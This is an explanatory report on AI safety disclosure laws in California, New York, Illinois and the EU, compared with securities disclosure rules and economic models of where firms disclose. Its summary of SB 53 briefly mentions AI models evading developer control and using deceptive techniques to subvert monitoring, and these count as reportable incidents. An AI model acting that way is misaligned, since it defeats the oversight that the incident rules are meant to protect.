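# Mandatory safety disclosure by AI developers and shifts in communication channels

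## What AI and securities disclosure rules require, and through which channels

Mandatory safety disclosure laws require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on the dangers of those models and how they manage them. California's law has been in force since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union (EU) places comparable duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Before these laws, developers largely decided what to publish about safety and where.

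A developer subject to a disclosure law that learns something worrying about its model might publish a document on its website, send a form to a state office, brief a few officials privately, post about it on social media or say nothing. Stock market regulators dealt with companies' choices about where to disclose information long before anyone regulated AI, and economists have measured how listed companies changed the channels they used when the rules changed. Much of what anyone can predict about AI developers is based on that experience.

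A disclosure channel is the route by which a firm gives out information, such as an official filing, its website, a confidential report or a private conversation. Required disclosure is information that a law obliges a firm to give to the public or to an agency. Voluntary disclosure is any other information the firm chooses to give out. Substitution occurs when a firm uses one channel less because it uses another more.

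Channels differ in reach (which people and institutions receive and notice the information) and in reliability (whether the information is complete, accurate and open to checking). A channel can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a chief executive's post may reach millions of people but omit unfavorable details that appear in a confidential report with a dozen readers.

### The securities system

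Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States file an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The annual report includes a "risk factors" section, which lists what could harm the company and its investors. Companies disclose urgent news on Form 8-K, which the SEC's *Form 8-K* describes as a "current report" on major events that shareholders should know about.

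The events that trigger a Form 8-K are mostly financial or corporate. The SEC's investor bulletin *How to Read an 8-K* lists examples such as bankruptcy, the early loss of a major customer's contract, the dismissal of an auditor and the resignation of a chief executive. Companies must report most of these within four business days, and anyone can read the filings in EDGAR, the SEC's online database. The form has no item for product safety, but companies may report anything they consider important under Item 8.01.

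The items on the list all concern material information. Information is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to think it important when deciding whether to buy or sell shares. A danger to the public counts only to the extent that it matters to that decision. AI safety laws use quite different tests.

Securities rules also restrict selective disclosure, which means giving material information to chosen recipients before, or instead of, the public. Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, a company that gives material information to certain recipients, such as market professionals, must generally give it to everyone at the same time. Filing a Form 8-K is one way to comply. A separate body of research covers how companies changed their habits in response.

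The channels overlap even within this system. Many companies announce quarterly results in a press release and attach the same release to a Form 8-K. The SEC notes that a company that waives its code of ethics for a top executive may disclose the waiver on its own website instead of in a filing.

Mayer Brown's *What's the Deal?* (2022) warns that a company that fails to file a Form 8-K on time may face claims under the antifraud provisions of the securities laws. The best known of these, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths, in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule applies to any channel, so a lie in an interview or a social media post can be as actionable as a lie in a filing. Both the SEC and investors who lose money can sue.

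### California's SB 53

California turned to disclosure after a more ambitious attempt failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that he then convened a group of experts to work out a policy framework. Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, about three months after the group's report.

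The law covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Its central term is catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of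 its developer or user.

A loss in share value does not count as property damage under SB 53. An event that made a developer's shares worthless could therefore be highly material under SEC rules but entirely outside SB 53, and an event covered by SB 53 could be immaterial under SEC rules.

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and conspicuously publish on its website a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California's law lists ten topics for the framework, including the capability thresholds that signal danger, the mitigations that follow, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law leaves the content to the firm. On a plain reading, a developer could therefore satisfy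 the item on outside testing by describing an approach that involves little of it.

Once a developer publishes its framework, though, failing to comply with it is itself a violation. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only include contact details, the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card or model card, the technical document that developers already tend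 to issue with a new model, can serve as the report if it contains this information.

The statute defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company therefore does not have to publish a report on a model that it keeps for its own staff.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing to the Office. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

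**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition has four parts:

- unauthorized access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
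- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the part on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The theft of a model's weights is not a critical safety incident under the reporting chapter if nobody gets hurt.

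These reports are also exempt from public records requests. The Office or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

If the Office designates a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, developers may follow that rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to send anything to California.

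**Redactions.** Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but need not file it with anyone.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not exempt.

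This provision is the closest to securities law. It covers statements generally, not only the documents the statute requires, so it applies to a reassuring post or interview as much as to a framework. It does not give anyone a right to be told about a risk the company has not mentioned.

**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the chapter sets no fine if they don't.

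Employees are another channel for disclosure. SB 53 forbids developers to stop staff who handle critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain superiors, or to punish them for doing so. The press is not among the listed recipients. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

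### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was first designed separately from California's SB 53 but ended up close to it. According to a legal summary by Pozza, Scott and White (2026), the Governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeats most of SB 53 word for word: the definitions, the ten framework topics, the transparency report, the redactions and the ban on false statements. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

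The larger differences are in who receives reports and how soon they are due. Reports in New York go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. A developer there must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for dispute about when the period began. Developers that report under an equivalent federal rule must still send New York a copy. The New York office must also agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries.

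New York also requires a filing that resembles corporate registration. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, renewed every two years, that identifies the company, its contacts and its major owners. For a privately held developer, the major owners are everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The office publishes the list of companies that have filed. It can also write new rules, which the New York State Legislature said might cover publication requirements and information after an incident. New York could therefore later open up information it keeps confidential in 2027 without a new statute.

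Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts a year later. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours. The summaries in transparency reports must be machine-readable, which could make it much easier to compare developers.

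Illinois adds an annual independent audit of compliance with the framework and publication duties, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Illinois and California both provide for anonymous internal reporting by whistleblowers, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, so the law firm is wrong to say that Illinois goes beyond California on these points. It does go beyond New York, whose act has no whistleblower provisions.

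Both newer laws raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that both also bar lawsuits by private parties. California's law does not expressly bar them, but only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty. It also lets employees sue over retaliation.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and explains how to meet these legal duties. Regulators will presume that signatories that adhere to the Code comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty.

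Under the Code, a developer must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before placing a model on the market. According to a summary by the Dutch organization ALLAI (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and the assessment and mitigation of its systemic risks. No American state receives a comparable report before release. Signatories publish summarized versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

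Developers also report serious incidents to the AI Office, by deadlines that depend on the harm. According to the law firm BCLP, for example, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. On the timetable Hill reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office's power to enforce these rules began in August 2026 for new models and will extend to existing models in August 2027.

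### Which duties inform the public

The table sets the duties side by side, with Form 8-K for comparison. The state penalties apply to large frontier developers.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Public or confidential | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K (US securities law) | SEC, through EDGAR | Four business days for most events | Public | SEC enforcement; possible antifraud liability |
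| Safety framework (California, New York; Illinois from 2028) | Developer's website | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Public, with redactions | California: up to $1m per violation. New York, Illinois: up to $1m, then $3m |
| Transparency report (all three states) | Developer's website | Before or at deployment | Public, with redactions | As for the framework |
| Internal-use risk summary (all three states) | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: emergency management agency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Confidential | As for the framework |
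| Critical safety incident report (all three states) | Same agencies; in Illinois also the Attorney General | California: 15 days. New York, Illinois: 72 hours. Imminent danger: 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Confidential; later a yearly anonymized report | As for the framework |
| Independent audit report (Illinois) | Developer's website; copy to the agency and Attorney General | Yearly from 2028; publication within 30 days of receipt | Public, with redactions | Up to $1m, then $3m |
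| Disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | Same agencies | New York: every two years. Illinois: yearly | Filed with the agency; list of filers public | $1,000 per day |
| Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office | Before market placement | To the regulator; public summary where necessary | Fines under the AI Act: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Serious incident report (EU) | AI Office | Two days (critical infrastructure), five days (cybersecurity breach) | To the regulator | As for the Model Report |

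The American laws divide disclosures fairly cleanly between the public and government agencies. Developers publish their safety plans, and their test results when they release a model. They report to an agency what happens after release and what they learn about models they use only in-house. The public can therefore read how a developer plans to prevent a catastrophe within days of a launch. If something then goes wrong, the law entitles the public to an anonymized summary. The first summaries are due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the laws cover so few developers, these summaries may have to be vague to avoid identifying the companies involved.

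The California Legislature explained this secrecy in the bill itself, finding that publishing incident reports, internal-use assessments or employees' reports might endanger people or hamper efforts to deal with an incident. That is a sensible concern about details such as an unpatched weakness, but the exemption covers the whole report, and the concern is a weaker reason to withhold the fact that an incident occurred.

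Regulation FD restricts companies from telling a few people what the market does not know, whereas the incident provisions of the AI laws direct reports to a small group of official recipients and do not require prompt disclosure to the public. These provisions do not forbid a developer to publish its own account of an incident. Whether the public hears promptly therefore depends on voluntary disclosure, and the company chooses the channel, form and level of detail.

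### "Trust but verify"

The stated case for disclosure comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Newsom convened. The report takes no position on any bill but bases its principles on "trust but verify". This means recognizing that developers know their technology best, while enabling others to check developers' claims independently by giving whistleblowers and outside researchers legal protection.

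Their evidence that the public knew too little came from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The scores are based on reports the developers submitted themselves, and they measure how much companies disclose, not whether it is true.

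The report used the tobacco industry to illustrate that second problem. In the 1950s, cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty, while companies' own research confirmed the harm. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly said they were not ascribing the same motives to AI companies. They concluded that transparency alone is insufficient, because a company can distort public understanding even when evidence exists, and that independent verification is also needed.

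They also said that disclosures should generally go to the public, since citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harm from a technology and governments have limited resources. They allowed exceptions for sensitive commercial information, which could go to a government that keeps it secure, and for details of specific vulnerabilities, which should first reach those able to fix them. They observed that some incident reporting systems, such as NASA's for aviation safety, promise confidentiality to encourage reports. SB 53 broadly follows this pattern, though it makes confidentiality the rule for every incident report.

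The Legislature was more selective about verification. Two of SB 53's opening findings repeat principles from the report almost word for word, but each omits a reference to verification. Bommasani and colleagues had written that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust "as part of a trust-but-verify approach"; the first finding lists the same benefits but leaves out the quoted phrase. The second repeats their list of key instruments, which includes whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing, but leaves out third-party evaluations. SB 53 still requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to report how far those evaluators took part, but it does not require them to hire any.

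Illinois will restore some verification from 2028 by giving an outside auditor access to the unredacted versions of the documents a large developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. State agencies will receive a redacted version of the audit report.

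## Models of why a firm moves information when disclosure becomes compulsory

The economic theory of disclosure starts with firms that are free to say nothing. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that such firms may still reveal almost everything, because outsiders draw conclusions from silence. Later theorists worked out why firms stay silent anyway, and how a law that compels one announcement affects a firm's other announcements.

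### The unraveling argument

Suppose outsiders care about a model's score on a safety test, from 0 (worst) to 100, and that every score is equally likely. Each developer knows its own score. Publishing costs nothing, and readers can verify whatever a developer publishes, so nobody can lie.

If every developer kept quiet, readers would assume the average score, 50, for all of them. Developers above 50 would therefore gain by publishing. Readers would then know that the silent developers scored between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Those above 25 would now gain by publishing, the estimate for the rest would drop to 12.5, and so on until only a developer with the worst possible score had nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives two conditions for it, that disclosure is free and that outsiders know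 the firm has the information.

**Costs.** In *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), a firm whose information is worth x discloses it if x − c ≥ P, where c is the cost of disclosure and P is the value outsiders assign to a silent firm. P must equal the average value of the silent firms, which are those with x below P + c. In the example, that average is (P + c)/2, so P equals c and every developer scoring below 2c stays silent. If c is 10 points, developers scoring below 20 stay silent, and readers correctly assume that they average 10. A developer scoring 15 would get 5 by publishing but gets 10 by staying silent.

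Most of the cost of disclosure may come from revealing the information rather than from preparing the document. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defined proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows, for example because rivals use it. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* tested whether such costs matter, using a legal doctrine that US state courts adopted at different times. The doctrine lets a company stop a departing employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably expose the company's secrets. Once its secrets are safer from that kind of leak, a company has more to lose by publishing them. Companies responded by disclosing less about who their customers were, especially in industries that new competitors could easily enter.

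**Doubt about what the firm knows.** Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling also stops when a firm cannot prove that it has nothing to reveal. Suppose half of all developers have never run the test. A silent developer may be hiding a bad score or may have no score, so readers treat it as if it had scored about 41. Developers that have run the test therefore publish only scores above that. Even if one developer in ten has no score, those that score below 24 stay silent.

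A developer can deliberately create this kind of doubt by not running a test, because a duty to report test results doesn't cover tests that were never run. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a sender who privately chooses what to learn before deciding what to reveal.

Bertomeu and colleagues use a single disclosure cost to represent both the expense of disclosing and outsiders' doubt about whether a firm has information. In their model, a firm with no information faces an infinite cost, and outsiders never know exactly what cost a particular firm faces. This matches behavior better than one fixed cost, under which no firm would volunteer bad news below the cutoff, because a substantial share of the managers' earnings forecasts they studied was bad news. They also found that unraveling can still occur with positive costs when very bad outcomes are common, because other firms disclose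 to avoid being taken for one of the worst cases. Catastrophic risk from AI might fit this pattern, but the argument only works if readers notice a firm's silence and think about what it means.

**Inattentive readers.** Readers often fail to treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and on average senders predicted the receivers' behavior accurately. If a quarter of readers in the example take silence to mean an average score of 50, developers below 20 stay silent even when publishing is free.

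Some readers notice neither a disclosure nor its absence, which reduces what a developer gains by publishing but not the cost. If that cost is 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent when all readers are attentive, and developers below 40 stay silent when only half are.

Misreading can also increase disclosure. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) assumes that readers receive each disclosure with some random error. A firm with mediocre news may then gain by publishing, since readers could mistake it for a better one, and every firm may disclose even at a small cost. At higher costs the model has two possible equilibria, and in one of them a further rise in cost increases disclosure. The usual assumption that firms disclose less when disclosure costs more may therefore not hold.

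Unraveling also requires an audience that responds to small differences. A share price can move with every piece of news, but *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that a policymaker may have only a few alternatives to choose from. If an agency can only allow a release or block it, a developer gains nothing by revealing a result that would not change the decision.

### Redaction and substitution

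A firm that must disclose still decides how much to put in the required document and what to say elsewhere. Heinle, Samuels and Taylor (2023), in *Disclosure Substitution*, model a manager who can redact parts of a required disclosure and can also make a voluntary one. The required document is detailed, like a financial statement, while the voluntary one is a summary, like an earnings forecast, and each has its own cost. For example, a competitor may be able to exploit the prices and quantities in a contract but learn little from a forecast of total profit. Investors who lose the details have more use for the summary, so in the model a manager who redacts becomes more likely to publish a forecast.

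*Disclosure Substitution* tests this on filings that the SEC allowed companies to redact for competitive reasons, such as an American Airlines contract to buy aircraft with the prices and payment terms removed. Companies issued forecasts in 50% of the years in which they redacted nothing and in 59% of the years in which they redacted one filing. The figure was 72% in years with four or more redacted filings, though that group has only 83 observations. Companies that redact differ from others in many ways, and comparing each company with itself in other years reduced the overall gap from 10 percentage points to 3. The same comparison found about 0.8 more press releases a year, against an average of 24. Both differences are small, and a major new contract could lead a company to redact a filing and issue a forecast in the same year without one causing the other.

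A forecast may also be a poor replacement for the information a company redacts. *Does Voluntary Non-Earnings Disclosure Substitute for Redacted Proprietary Contract Information?* (2023) found that companies that redacted information from contracts volunteered more news of all kinds, but investors' extra uncertainty fell only with Form 8-K news about matters other than earnings. By analogy, a developer that redacts how its model failed a test but publishes an overall risk rating has moved to another channel without replacing the information.

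Redaction also depends on who approves it. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, studied redaction when companies needed the SEC's permission for it. The two researchers expected it to widen the gap between buying and selling prices, as happens when some traders know more than others. In 2019, changes under the federal FAST Act reduced the SEC's oversight. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that companies then redacted more often and that insider trading became more pronounced, which suggests that some of the hidden information mattered to investors. Developers in California need no approval to redact, so the SEC's system after 2019 is the closer precedent.

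A duty to disclose can also reduce voluntary disclosure by making readers think better of silent developers. Suppose a law compels every developer with a score below 10 to publish it, while voluntary publication still lowers a developer's payoff by 10 points. Readers now know that a silent developer scored at least 10. The value of staying silent rises from 10 points to 20, and the silent developers are now those scoring between 10 and 30 rather than those below 20. The law reveals the lowest scores, but developers scoring between 20 and 30, who would otherwise have published, stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues cite earlier models with a related effect, in which compulsory reporting of bad news reduces what firms spend on proving their good news. They also cite models in which voluntary certification adds information beyond what the law requires.

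Firms sometimes volunteer bad news for their own benefit. *Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures* (Cianciaruso and Sridhar, 2018) models a manager who may learn a period's earnings before the required announcement, along with growth prospects that outsiders cannot verify. Releasing weak earnings early can then signal confidence about growth. The paper cites a survey of executives in which companies that said they released bad news faster than good had average sales growth of 9.4%, while sales at companies that said the reverse shrank by 0.9%. An AI developer might similarly publish a worrying result because it is confident it can fix the problem.

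### Damages and materiality

Dye showed in 2017 that making firms pay for withholding information can reduce disclosure. If investors can recover compensation for what a company hid, they lose less by overpaying for its shares. They therefore discount a silent company's shares less, which makes staying silent more attractive.

*Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) gives an equation for how much damages raise the cutoff for disclosure. Applied to the example in which half of developers have no score and publishing is free, it puts the cutoff at 41 without damages, 45 if investors recover half of what they overpaid, and 50 if they recover all of it.

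They then asked whether the result holds over time. In their model, a company must publish its value at the start and end of a period, and in between its managers receive private estimates at random moments. Under a "sparing" strategy, managers disclose only estimates above a moving cutoff. Investors become more suspicious as the silence lengthens, and the company's market value drifts down. Under a "candid" strategy, managers disclose every estimate. Silence then means no news has arrived, so the value holds steady, provided investors recognize which strategy the company follows.

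Managers in the model gain from a higher share price, lose something by being candid for too long, and face damages if the company's value turns out lower than investors expected. If they start by disclosing sparingly, higher damages raise the cutoff for disclosure, so they reveal less at first but switch to candor sooner.

Dye found that when damages are low, raising them reduces disclosure overall. Above a critical level, raising them increases disclosure, and at a still higher level the company is always candid. If managers lose little by being candid, there is no low range in which raising damages reduces disclosure.

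The materiality standard in this model is the fall in value that a company can cause without owing damages. Under a higher standard, investors recover less, so they penalize silence more and the cutoff falls. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski conclude that a higher standard also brings candor sooner, but their account of the switching times supports this only over part of the range. As the standard rises from zero, the switch to candor at first comes later, then earlier, and at very high standards it may never come.

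In a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024), managers who hide bad news suffer a fixed loss of reputation. Managers then disclose good news and very bad news but withhold anything in between. An AI developer following that pattern would publish a clean test result and admit to a disaster but withhold a worrying result.

The paradox depends on compensation, and under the state AI laws developers pay fines but the public is not compensated. A larger fine therefore gives readers no reason to worry less about silence. In the model, companies are also liable for silence itself, whereas the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an omission is actionable under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. California's ban on false statements has the same limit, so the model applies better to the duties to report incidents and test results than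 to that ban.

In the model, liability for silence also makes some companies pay even though they received no information, because they cannot prove that they received none.

### An invented example: one unfavorable test result

The developer and the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has tested whether its model can break into computer networks unaided and got a bad result, 30 on the scale from 0 to 100. Each point in the public's estimate of the result is worth $1 million to the developer. Half of all developers have not run the test, so the public estimates a silent developer's result at about 41.

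The developer can publish the result in a formal safety report, which costs $3 million and reaches a quarter of the audience. An honest blog post costs $1 million and reaches everyone. A confidential filing with a state agency costs $0.5 million and does not reach the public. The developer could also write a blog post that falsely implies a score of 70. A fifth of the people who see only the post would believe it, and the rest would ignore it. Anyone who has read the safety report would know the truth.

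| Where the result goes | Calculation | Value to the developer ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 41 | 41.0 |
| Confidential filing | 41 − 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Safety report | ¼ × 30 + ¾ × 41 − 3 | 35.3 |
| Honest blog post | 30 − 1 | 29.0 |
| Safety report and honest blog post | 30 − 3 − 1 | 26.0 |
| Nowhere, with a false blog post | ⅕ × 70 + ⅘ × 41 − 1 | 45.8 |
| Safety report, with a false blog post | ¼ × 30 + ¾ × (⅕ × 70 + ⅘ × 41) − 3 − 1 | 38.6 |

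With no rule, a developer unwilling to lie does best by saying nothing, and one willing to lie publishes the false post.

Now suppose the law requires the result to appear in the safety report and regulates no other channel. The developer's best lawful choice is to publish both the report and the false post, for $38.6 million. A quarter of the audience reads the true result, and the rest see only the post. If the duty covers only the confidential filing, an honest developer files the result, for $40.5 million, and the public learns nothing.

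A ban on false statements in every channel, with no duty to report, rules out both options that involve the false post, so the developer does best by not disclosing the result at all. Readers are protected from a false claim but do not learn about the test. With both rules in force, the developer publishes the safety report and writes no post, so three-quarters of the audience receives neither the result nor a false claim about it from the developer.

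All of this assumes the developer obeys the law. The false post is worth $4.8 million more than silence. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a developer with a 10% chance of being caught for a single violation faces an expected fine of at most $100,000. To deter the post at that chance of detection, exposure would have to cost the developer about $48 million, most of it in lost customers, investors or staff.

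If developers do obey the ban, it could also have an effect that the table leaves out. Readers value silence at 41 only because developers that never ran the test cannot prove that they didn't. Under an effective ban, these developers could say so and readers could believe them. If they all did, readers would infer that the developers still silent were hiding their results, and unraveling would start again. Silence would be worth about 1 point, and the honest blog post, at $29 million, would become the best choice. This would not happen if developers generally made a habit of not commenting on their tests.

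### Telling the responses apart

The models and the example suggest six ways in which developers might respond to a disclosure law.

| Response | When to expect it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Developers can redact the required document, or find another channel cheaper | Particular facts disappear from one channel and appear in another |
| Complementarity | The required document raises questions that the developer wants to answer, or early bad news signals confidence | Voluntary statements add new facts while the required document stays as full as before |
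| Silence | Publishing is costly, outsiders cannot tell what the developer knows, and penalties are small | An audit, lawsuit or whistleblower shows that the developer had the result and published it nowhere |
| Private talk | A few people value the information highly and are unlikely to pass it on | Customers, investors or officials act on it before publication |
| Use of exempt recipients | The rule restricts or burdens disclosure to some recipients and leaves others out | Contact with the exempt group grows after the rule starts, while contact with others does not |
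| Exit from the rule's scope | Compliance costs more than the activity that triggers it is worth | Developers cluster just below a threshold, or keep models for internal use |

Counting documents would not distinguish the first two models. Blog posts might increase after a law takes effect because developers have more news, or because AI attracts more attention. A better test would track particular facts, such as the results of one kind of evaluation, across channels. It would also compare developers that the law covers with similar ones that it does not, over the same period.

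Silence is harder to detect than redaction because, from outside, it looks the same as having no information. An auditor in Illinois will be able to tell from the unredacted safety documents whether a developer removed a result, but may have no way of knowing about a result the developer never put in them.

Private talk may leave traces in what its recipients do, such as the insider trading that Thompson and colleagues measured. When a firm shares information with exempt recipients, the clue is a change in who receives it after the rule takes effect. Outside evaluators are one such group under SB 53, which does not count their access as deployment. A developer that gives them more early access could be postponing publication or improving its testing. Knowing what the evaluators may publish, and when, would help to distinguish the two.

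Exit is easiest to see near a numerical threshold. A small developer might stay below SB 53's revenue or computing threshold, but the largest companies cannot realistically stay below either. They can instead delay a release and use the model internally, which postpones the public transparency report. A growing gap between the end of training and release would be consistent with this, though developers also delay releases for commercial reasons or to do more safety work. The internal-use summaries that might show the reason for a delay are confidential.

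## Before-and-after studies of the ban on selective disclosure

Until Regulation FD took effect on 23 October 2000, an American public company could give analysts and large investors news that nobody else had. After that, companies generally had to tell everyone or nobody. Because the rule closed one channel on a known date, economists have used it to study where information goes when firms lose a channel.

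A company that used to brief analysts privately can comply with the rule by announcing the same news publicly or by not disclosing it at all. It can also keep talking to analysts in private, at the risk that something it says will count as material.

### How companies briefed analysts

Sell-side analysts work for brokerages, where they forecast companies' earnings and recommend buying or selling their shares. Before the ban, an analyst could ask a company's finance chief about a forecast and learn whether it was too high or too low. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which adopted Regulation FD, says many companies gave early warning of their results to analysts or selected institutional investors, such as large investment funds, who could then trade before everyone else.

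The SEC also feared that managers used information to reward favorable coverage, and it cited reports of companies excluding critical analysts from calls and meetings. Insider trading law was of limited use because the Supreme Court had held in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983) that an analyst who received a tip was liable only if the insider had breached a fiduciary duty by giving it.

An official who privately tells an analyst that earnings will be above, below or even in line with forecasts has probably broken Regulation FD. A company that discovers an accidental disclosure must inform the public within 24 hours or before the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later. It may do so through Form 8-K, a press release sent through a news wire or a conference call that anyone can join. Officials may still give analysts minor facts, which a skilled analyst can combine into a revealing "mosaic".

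The restriction covers disclosure to brokers, investment managers, funds and any shareholder likely to trade on the news, but not to journalists, customers or government agencies. People who agree to keep the information confidential are exempt. Credit rating agencies were also exempt at first.

Opponents, including large brokerages, predicted a "chilling effect" in which companies unsure of what counted as material would stop talking informally to anyone. The SEC narrowed its draft in response. The final rule applies only to senior officials and people who regularly deal with investors, and investors cannot sue over a breach of the rule alone. The SEC must also prove that the official knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and nonpublic. Commissioner Laura Unger still voted against the rule because she expected the chilling effect to outweigh the benefits.

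Some companies had widened access to their conference calls before the rule took effect. InvestmentNews' *When Street quakes, SEC wants you to know why* reported a survey in which 82% of companies gave retail investors live access to their calls, up from 29% two years earlier. The SEC thought its public campaign against selective disclosure might explain part of the shift. If so, comparing the months just before and after October 2000 understates what regulators achieved. Researchers making that comparison may instead attribute to the rule a trend that was already under way, if cheap internet broadcasting explains the shift.

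### Surveys from the first year

*Regulation Fair Disclosure Revisited* (Unger, 2001) gathered eight surveys about the rule's first year. Several asked whether companies were giving out more or less information than before.

| Respondents in 2001 | More | Same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 577 investor relations professionals | 28% | 48% | 24% |
| 164 company executives | 31% | 44% | 23% |
| 62 securities lawyers, about their clients | 45% | 24% | 26% |
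| 423 analysts and portfolio managers (March) | 14% | not reported | 57% |
| 303 analysts and portfolio managers (October) | 18% | 24% | 51% |

Both sides could be right, because an analyst who has lost private briefings receives less information even if the company publishes more. Both also had an interest in their answers, since analysts wanted their access back and companies did not want to look secretive.

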